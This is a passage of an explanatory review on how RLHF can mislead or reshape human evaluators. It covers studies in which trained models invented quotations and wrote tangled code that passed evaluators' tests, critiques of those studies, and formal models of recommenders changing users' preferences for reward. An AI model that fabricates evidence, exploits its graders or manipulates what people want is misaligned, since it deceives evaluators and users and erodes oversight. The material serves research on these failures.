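The first two columns also show which mistakes the evaluators made. If correctness stays the same, the change in approval is the number of extra wrong outputs approved minus the number of extra right ones rejected. The change in the error rate is the sum of the two. In the programming setting, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and rejected no more right ones. With the task-specific reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 but also rejected about 5 more right ones. That learner therefore became more convincing only when it was wrong, and its evaluators ended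 up wrong more than half the time.

The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people do not explain the results. Reduced effort does not explain them either, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

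Wen and colleagues also trained learners directly on the oracle reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false approval rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing because training had not rewarded convincing arguments, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

But rewarding correctness does not always keep outputs easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to solve school mathematics problems correctly. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than before. Evaluators can make more errors even when the model is not rewarded for persuading them, so a higher error rate alone is not evidence of the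 belief route. The rise in false approval is more specific evidence of that route.

The same team also rewarded a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept. Over successive rounds, people also caught fewer of its errors. The human test was a pilot with acknowledged design flaws, but it supports the idea that what fools an automatic grader can also fool a person, which Wen and colleagues' argument requires.

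### How the wrong answers persuaded people

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. This evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and became more convincing afterwards. One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. The trained model chose the wrong option, that publishers would gain funds, and supported it with a quotation full of figures about national economies. The evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, and the one who judged this answer agreed with it, citing the statistics.

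The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong option, which could mislead even evaluators who looked them up. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, it defended one option throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning was harder to notice.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer helper functions and more branching. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their tests, the kind of check the training reward had imitated. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting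 model's program failed at least one of the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the official ones. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

None of this shows that the learner knew its answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model trained to write such code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a result shows only that the probe failed to transfer between the two tasks. The relevant signal may still be there, or there may have been little to find, since a learner that is guessing has no hidden knowledge of the right answer.

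### What the learner and its graders could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) concluded that the learner had indeed been guessing. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had set out to extend the experiment, not to criticize it. Using the original code with the general reward model, they reproduced the training pattern, in which the reward-model score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained learners gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's released starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

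They traced this to the length of the prompts. In both reading settings, the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. In 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that it did not. A learner given such a passage can seldom earn more reward by finding the right answer, but it can still earn more by arguing better for a guess.

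The reward models had no access to the passage. The task-specific one received only the question, the two options and the learner's response, both in training and when scoring the learner. The judges whose verdicts it imitated also lacked the full passage, but some heard a debate between opposing sides, and a tool showed them which quotations really appeared in the text. Without such help, the reward model could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones, and could learn only which arguments tend to sound right.

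The general reward model had learned from ordinary chatbot conversations, and it scored the learner without seeing the passage. Even a nearly perfect judge could not have told what a story said from only a question and an argument, so the reward model could not penalize a well-written fabrication.

The faults in the programming setting were milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, so the learner sometimes had to write a program without knowing the whole task. It may have added complicated code to cover cases that the missing text might have mentioned. Programs also could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code over readable code, because an unfinished program scores badly. Both limits could have made programs harder for people to follow. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the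 effect in programming. The learner trained on all the official tests showed no comparable rise in false approval. If it worked under the same limits, as seems likely, the limits alone did not produce such a rise, which offers some support for their view.

Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these features, but an appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. Still, a reader who missed the table would have assumed that the grader could check the answers, and the main text describes the whole procedure as a standard RLHF pipeline.

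### The corrected rerun

The critics then reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the learner and the reward model. This required a model that could take in more text, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also revised the reward model's instructions and had the learner reason before answering.

This time reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Answering honestly earned reward once the learner could find the right answer and the grader could recognize it.

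To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues removed it again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which accuracy falls as reward rises, did not return. This suggests that the missing text does not fully explain the pattern, although they attribute it entirely to that text. They did not test the changes to the model and instructions separately. They argue, fairly, that the original result is fragile either way.

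The rerun also had no human evaluators, so although it challenges the finding that RLHF failed to improve correctness, it does not directly challenge the finding that wrong answers became more convincing. The corrected learner was still wrong 28% of the time, and people might have caught those errors either more or less often than before. The run with the missing text has the same limitation, because a learner whose accuracy stays at chance can still become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reply that a learner must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But even when the score rises along with accuracy, better rhetoric may account for part of the increase.

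Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors. The team had a small academic budget and did not rerun the task-specific or programming settings.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the training rewards were part of the design. They called the work a *model organism*, a system built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study it. They had never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. In their view the deception was still unintended, because exploiting a flawed reward model is very different from fooling a real person. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They added that common training software cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They accepted that intention is a matter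 of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intended.

The reply is strongest on intention, since a flawed reward is not an instruction to deceive, but it is weaker on realism. A person with three minutes, like the evaluators in the study, can look up a quotation or read the most relevant page, so a learner that invents quotations runs some risk of being caught. That risk is absent with a reward model that doesn't have the passage, because it can't check the quotations. Describing the work as a model organism also narrows the original claim, which was that misleading behaviour emerges from "standard, innocuous practices".

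Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clearly true in theory and note that it has happened in products trained on users' feedback. The two sides disagree about how far ordinary RLHF with paid raters reveals this incentive, and how strongly learners then pursue it.

Together, the two studies support the conclusion that when a learner can rarely find the right answer and its grader cannot check, training can produce wrong answers that convince people who have the evidence but little time. Training can improve accuracy a great deal when the learner can find the answer and the grader can check it. The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The programming result is the better evidence, since its faults were milder and its reward resembled what hurried evaluators do. The belief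 route is probably most advantageous on tasks that are too hard for the learner and too slow for the evaluator to check.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports on models rewarded only for shifting a receiver's belief. Against a stubborn receiver, they went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. In ordinary RLHF, however, a model can also earn reward by being right. No one appears to have published a rerun of the human study with a corrected pipeline, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* still treats the 2024 experiment as the closest earlier result.

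### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would give the full passage to the learner, the reward model and the raters. It would also control time pressure in the training data, which the original reading task did not do. One group of raters would judge answers in three minutes, and another would judge the same answers with no time limit. The researchers would train one reward model on each set of ratings, then train two copies of the same starting model, one against each reward model.

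New evaluators with three minutes per answer would then judge the starting model and both trained learners. The main measure would be how often they approve wrong answers to questions that all three models got wrong. An equal number of right answers would be mixed in so that evaluators could not assume an answer was wrong. If approval of wrong answers rose only for the learner trained on hurried ratings, it would be learning to mislead because of time pressure in ordinary RLHF. If it rose equally for both learners, the cause would be a shared effect of the two kinds of training, such as more fluent writing. If it rose for neither, the critics' result for reward models would also hold for people, at least on this task.

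If evaluators approve 41% of the starting model's wrong answers, as in one of the original settings, detecting a rise of ten points with 80% probability would take about 390 wrong answers per model, assuming independent judgments. With an equal number of right answers added, three models would need about 2,340 judgments. At three minutes each, that is 117 hours, compared with 150 for the original human study. The evaluators could then read the passages in full and judge the same answers again, which would show how much of their approval had depended on not having time to check.

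## Changing what people want: the conspiracy recommender example

More time and fuller evidence can protect evaluators from false beliefs, but not from a learner that changes what they want, because people with new wants can give a high rating that is both sincere and well informed. Carroll and colleagues analyze this preference route in the 2024 paper that describes Alice and her diet. In their main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want the system to show him any, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. But seeing them turns him into one, and he then wants the system to keep showing them.

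### A decision process with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's "cognitive state" at the time. The result is a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, with the transition rule

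T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Each R_θ can also score steps where the person is in a different cognitive state, so the model can represent Bob's current objection to a future where he happily watches conspiracy videos.

Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him influenced at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to natural. His rewards for each step are:

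| Bob's state | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Never showing the user conspiracies is the best policy by his natural wants, but always showing them is best by his influenced wants. No policy is best by both, so the process is *normatively ambiguous*. The developers have to decide which wants to use for scoring policies, and each choice gives the learner a different objective.

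Because θ also covers beliefs, the same numbers would fit if Bob watched only because the videos had misled him. To make this a case of the preference route, suppose that Bob comes to like the videos and would still like them if he learned they were wrong.

### When influence pays

A recommender trained on clicks scores each step by how the user reacts at that step, and so by the wants they have at the time. The total is the *real-time reward*:

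U_RT = sum over t of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the learner adds up rewards. Starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

| Horizon | Do nothing at every step | Show conspiracies at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure earns −100 where doing nothing would have earned 10, so the recommender starts 110 points behind. Each later exposure earns 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90 points, so it takes two to come out ahead. With any horizon longer than two steps, the recommender earns most by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one.

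Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person whose wants can change from one set to another but not back, in a setting without chance events. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, a learner maximizing real-time reward does best by influencing the person whenever the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the total gain grows with every further step. Bob can change back, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the reasoning is the same.

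A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob ends up better off because 800 is more than 100, but this assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after the change, and that well-being adds up over time. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob might also have scored the first exposure far lower if he had known that his later self's scores would outweigh his. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his scores, and the two could keep countering each other indefinitely.

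The influence in another of the paper's examples is harder to defend. The person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence raises both scores by 20, to 25 and 20, so the person prefers inaction at every step, whether or not they have been influenced. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, but influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward still favours influence because it raises the person's later scores.

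### Scoring by initial wants, and reward lock-in

An obvious repair is to score every step by the wants the person had at the start:

U_IR = sum over t of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The *initial reward* for natural Bob is −1,000 for ten steps of conspiracies and 100 for ten steps of inaction, so the recommender leaves him alone. Training against a frozen reward model resembles this objective if the model captures what a user wanted when the developers collected the data. The match is approximate because real reward models usually combine many people's judgments.

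The repair works only if Bob's initial wants are worth keeping. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn what he wants, ten steps of conspiracies score 1,000 and ten steps of inaction score −1,000. Left alone, he would return to his natural wants after one step, but the recommender prevents this. If he recovers by chance, it shows him more conspiracies until he relapses, even though he then scores them at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the reward model may not fix it, because Bob would ask for conspiracies again while under their influence.

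The difference between the two objectives also appears in a thought experiment based on the cooking game *Overcooked*. The player at first enjoys only carrying plates, but comes to enjoy a task more each time they do it. A dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who liked carrying onions would have more to enjoy. A robot partner that maximizes real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player starts carrying onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward has an incentive to stop the player from ever trying onions, even when carrying one would improve the team's score.

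Maximizing initial reward can even push people away from their initial wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although each step is worth −10 by his new wants. An assistant that maximizes real-time reward would leave him alone.

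### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Bob's recommender gains no reward within two steps from influencing him, so its developers could try a shorter horizon. This prevents the learner from discovering influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and it removes the incentive for influence if the gains come late. But it also excludes later losses of reward, which can give the learner an incentive for other kinds of influence.

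The paper uses clickbait as its example. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary news earns 2 clicks per visit and clickbait earns 3, but that a user disappointed by clickbait clicks on nothing at the next visit. Clickbait earns more with a horizon of one visit, but with a horizon of two, starting with clickbait earns 3 clicks and starting with news earns at least 4. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted, which takes more than one visit.

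The incentive to influence also doesn't have to grow or shrink steadily with the horizon. In one constructed case, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy only at horizons from 6 to 15. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would see no influence and could wrongly assume that a horizon of 10 was safe.

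Developers may also misjudge how long their system's horizon is, because a system that makes one choice at a time can look short-sighted. Suppose a recommender picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. That prediction reflects the video's later effects, because session watch time includes everything the user watches afterwards. The developers deploy the system, collect new sessions and retrain the predictor, and each round improves the policy as measured by session watch time. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and extra filters may weaken this effect, and nobody had measured by how much when the paper appeared.

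### Eight objectives

No horizon removes every incentive, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose wants they use. The third column shows what the system should do under each objective if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Wants used for scoring | Influence Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Yes, if the horizon exceeds two | Rewards creating wants that are easier to satisfy |
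| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Yes, even with a horizon of one | Ignores any objection he had before the influence |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | No | Locks in bad starting wants; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each step without the system | No | Can't improve on his natural development; still pushes Derek and serves clickbait |
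| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for one step only | No | Still serves clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to know which wants are correct |
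| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | No | Any version of him can veto a useful action |

Standard RLHF can resemble final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. It can also resemble myopic reward, because training usually optimizes one reply at a time. The label depends on whether we count each word fragment or each reply as a step, so we can't use it to determine which incentives a real system has.

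The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal for allowing good influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if every R_θ scores it at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of wants without being worse by another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. ParetoUD compares each version's scores only with that same version's other scores, so it avoids adding up points that mean different things to different selves.

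Natural Bob vetoes conspiracies, but influenced Bob could also veto a useful action that natural Bob would welcome, even if influenced Bob never comes to exist. This makes the safeguard strict, and in most of the paper's examples, ParetoUD recommends doing nothing. Its recommendations also depend on what counts as doing nothing. For a social media feed, the baseline could be posts in chronological order, a random selection or no platform at all, and the same policy could pass against one baseline and fail against another.

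### Can a formal test separate persuasion from manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues doubt that mathematics alone can settle this because of a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only the numbers must allow both kinds of influence or forbid both. Yet many people would object to Bob's recommender and welcome Diana's trainer.

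One objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on this, but doubt that developers could elicit all of those facts from people and express them as rewards. The model omits how the change happened. It records that an action moved Bob from one state to another, but not whether the action gave him a reason he could assess or wore him down by repetition. It also omits what people think about being changed, because each R_θ scores actions and outcomes but cannot directly score a move from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores, which would let Bob accept changing his mind after a good argument and reject changing it through repeated exposure.

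Philosophers have proposed tests for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Bob's recommender would pass that test, because the influence also changes his judgment. Richard Pettigrew therefore asks whether the person approves both before and after. This test rules out the recommender, but also Diana's trainer, because she objects while she is tired. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to whole sequences of actions and is cautious for the same reason. Even approval at both times doesn't prove that influence is legitimate, because the same false belief may lead a person to approve both times.

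Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging whether the whole path along which a person's preferences develop is coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They also point out that schools and public health programs shape preferences deliberately, often as part of their responsibility. Their conditions come closer than a reward table to what people mean by legitimate persuasion. But somebody still has to judge whether an endorsement is genuine, which is hard when the influence may also have produced the endorsement. A formal test can identify changes that deserve review, or block those that some version of the person rejects, but it can't certify a change as legitimate until someone has decided which means of influence are acceptable.

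### How easily stated preferences move

All of this assumes that a system can change what people want. Experiments show that evaluators' stated preferences, at least, can be loosely held. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the alternative. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the 20 choices, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. They failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

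In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response for its accuracy, citing the claim about brightness.

But the 91% figure overstates how often people changed their minds. Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 69 matched the response the participant had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to match either. An ordinary rating site would also have recorded the choice before the swap, so the swap would not have altered the training data. Earlier experiments that Wu cites come closer to showing a change in what people want. In one, false feedback about which faces people had chosen influenced their later choices. In another,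 secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

Wu also measured how randomly reversing some training labels affects a reward model. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in the smaller of two models, while the larger one required about 33%. Yet reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Reversals did far more damage when they fell on close comparisons, where people's preferences are presumably weakest. A learner's influence on raters could be even harder to notice than random reversals, because it would push labels in a consistent direction and could affect the test labels too.

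Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' ratings varied widely without any deception. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, and an equivalent request in different words at 0. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

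The team looked at 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They classified 25, including the greeting, as *non-attitudes*, meaning the person had no preference behind the ratings, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, meaning the person formed a preference while answering. In one of the 14, an annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

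Inconsistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so removing them shifted the harm labels toward more harmful. Part of this pattern may come from annotators who rate almost every prompt 100, since they look very consistent and also have a high average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

The designers of a feedback process can also change people's stated preferences on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the mathematical models that RLHF assumes. AI-written text can also influence people's stated views. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI response. Detailed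 responses in a moderately confident tone changed ratings the most overall. Very confident responses also shifted ratings, but led fewer people to switch sides.

### Unstable preferences and preferences that a learner has changed

Ratings this unstable can shift without any learner's influence. To show that a learner changed people's preferences to gain reward, researchers would need evidence that people exposed to its behaviour changed what they wanted more than similar people who weren't exposed, that the new preferences earned the learner more reward, and that training strengthened the behaviour because of that extra reward.

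The experiments on raters support only the general claim that people can be influenced. In the choice-blindness study, the experimenter swapped the responses. In the study of AI-written text, the researchers set the level of detail and confidence in advance, and no system earned reward for changing an opinion. Carroll and colleagues show how changing what people want can earn a system reward, but only in examples where they chose the numbers themselves. They leave open whether deployed recommenders have learned to influence people in harmful ways over the long term, and Wu did not test whether preferences drift when people use a system repeatedly. There is good evidence that people's stated preferences move and a sound argument that learners can have an incentive to move them, but little direct evidence that a learner has done so for reward.

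Weak preferences are easier to change, but their instability may also work against the learner, because influence increases total reward only if the change lasts long enough to make up for the reward lost in producing it. Suppose that each exposure leaves Bob influenced with probability p, and otherwise in his natural state. Showing him conspiracies at every step then earns a long-run average reward of 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, so influence is the better strategy only if p is above 55%. A rater who forms a new opinion of every answer on the spot may be easy to sway once, but the learner has little to gain from changing their tastes.

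Engagement figures alone can't show whether users' preferences have lastingly changed. The share of clicks going to conspiracy videos would also rise if uninterested users left, or if people clicked on more of these videos when they were tired. A stronger test would randomly assign users to the trained recommender or a chronological feed, and ask both groups what they want to see before the trial and again several weeks after it ends. If the recommender's users still wanted more conspiracy videos after learning the facts, and the shift had raised its reward, a further test could check whether the same shift occurs with a version trained over a horizon too short for the shift to increase its reward.

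## Tired or distressed raters: mood, fatigue and attention

A person's ratings can change between morning and evening because of mood, fatigue or attention, even if their tastes stay the same. These temporary conditions make up the state route. They can bias training even when the learner doesn't cause them, so we begin with raters who are tired or upset for other reasons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that people who work under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort, and that models trained on their choices learn to give such answers. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but do not claim that the condition of raters has affected any particular model. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers view large volumes of violent and abusive material with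 little support. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Strain could carry over if they also moderate content, or the comparisons themselves could cause it when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

### An average over rater states

Let s be the rater's state, such as rested or tired, and let r(A | s) be the score a rater in that state would give answer A. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these scores into a separate probability, P_s(A beats B), for each state.

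Preference data rarely record the rater's state, so the reward model learns from the average over all the states in which people gave their ratings:

P̄(A beats B) = average over s of P_s(A beats B).

If a fraction f of the ratings come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability by δ, the average probability moves from P₀ to P₀ + fδ.

Suppose rested raters choose A over B 40% of the time and tired raters do so 70% of the time. If half the raters are tired, A wins 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to this figure scores A 0.20 above B. Fitted only to rested raters' choices, it would score A 0.41 below B. The ranking reverses once more than a third of the raters are tired.

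Collecting more labels does not help, because the measured share still approaches 55% rather than 40%. It typically misses 55% by about 5 percentage points with 100 independent comparisons, and by about half a point with 10,000.

Whether errors survive averaging depends on whether they share a direction:

| Raters | A's share of wins | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| All rested | 40% | −0.41 |
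| Half tired, choosing A 70% of the time | 55% | +0.20 |
| Half tired, of whom half choose A 70% of the time and half 10% | 40% | −0.41 |
| Half tired, choosing at random | 45% | −0.20 |

In the third row, the tired raters' errors cancel out. In the last row, careless clicking makes the two answers look closer in quality but can't reverse their ranking. Fatigue can reverse a ranking only if tired raters favour something about A, such as its shorter length.

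Errors can survive without being correlated between raters, but correlation means developers have less independent evidence than they think. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

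The reward model's input includes the answers but not whether the rater was tired. If tired raters often favour short answers, the model learns to score short answers higher, and does so for every new answer. The learner then shifts toward short answers. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, a change of Δr in A's reward lead over B multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(Δr/β), where β is the penalty on drift. Here Δr is 0.61, so the odds rise 3.4-fold if β is 0.5 and about 430-fold if β is 0.1. Testing the reward model on held-out ratings from the same workforce would not expose the problem, because those ratings would contain the same bias.

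Comparisons do offer some protection, because a good mood that adds the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. With a thumbs-up button, the rater judges only one answer, so general cheerfulness or irritation affects the recorded rating.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to look for signs of the bias in finished models. Their pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how soon it turns to advice. They predict that strained raters would mainly affect replies about distress, while general training for warmth would affect all topics alike. But a company could produce the same pattern by deliberately training its model to be more comforting toward distressed people. Also, another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3's newly generated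 comparisons. The pilot can therefore test whether the measurements work, but it can't show how tired people rate replies. Testing their most direct prediction, that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

### Does labelling get worse as people tire?

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to recognize fatigue in sentiment labels. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in a training round and seven further batches. Runs of identical labels lengthened from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, as one would expect if the students were labelling without paying attention, but the trend was clear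 for only two of them. Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Longer runs can also come from a change in the tweets. If labels came in random order, in the same proportions as in the final dataset, runs would average about 1.6 labels. The average would be 1.5 for a batch with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral tweets, and 2 for one split evenly between negative and neutral. The drop in agreement also has other possible explanations. Agreement was 98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute and 65 for those labelled more than a day apart, and the time between students' labels grew as exams approached. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together. Labelling speed had no clear relationship with agreement.

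Larger datasets are more reassuring. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about nine million annotations by paid online workers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for image descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and rose slightly for checking other people's work. These workers could stop whenever they were tired, which a rater on a fixed shift may not be able to do. The study also followed workers over weeks or months, so averaging could have hidden a decline within each session. And it measured accuracy on tasks with fairly clear answers, whereas a tired rater's preferences might change without any answer being wrong.

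Motivation does seem to affect label quality. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired about 2,500 people to label medical images and told some of them that their work would be discarded. Those people produced lower-quality labels.

University grading provides evidence that raters' errors can lean in the same direction. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) reports that assignments graded later in a sequence received lower scores and more negative, less polite comments. The gap was about 3–4 points out of 100, according to Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading*. The software listed students alphabetically by default, which put those with surnames late in the alphabet at a disadvantage. The pattern reversed for a small group of instructors who graded from Z to A, according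 to The Hechinger Report, so it is unlikely that students with late surnames simply did worse work.

But order can affect ratings for reasons other than fatigue. Graders may become stricter after seeing the same mistake many times, or compare each assignment with the ones before. Even the order of two questions can matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech before offensive language, and 39.3% when asked about it afterwards.

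The best-known evidence on tired decision-makers comes from a study of judges who granted parole more often in the morning or after a food break. Critics argued that the study overestimated the effect, and an unpublished replication found a weaker one. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reviews this dispute and reports a stricter test on nurses at a Swedish medical advice line, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, so the study could compare nurses who had been working for hours with nurses who had just started, while calls reached both groups essentially at random. It also compared calls before and after breaks. The hypotheses were that tired nurses would fall back on their usual choice more often and rate cases as more urgent. In all the main tests, the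 data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

This result is strong evidence against a large, general effect of fatigue on judgment, though it does not rule out effects in particular jobs. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 papers, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts were less accurate after issuing many forecasts in a day. Andersson and colleagues object that most such studies let researchers decide afterwards what would count as fatigue.

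### Chocolate, sadness and other influences on ratings

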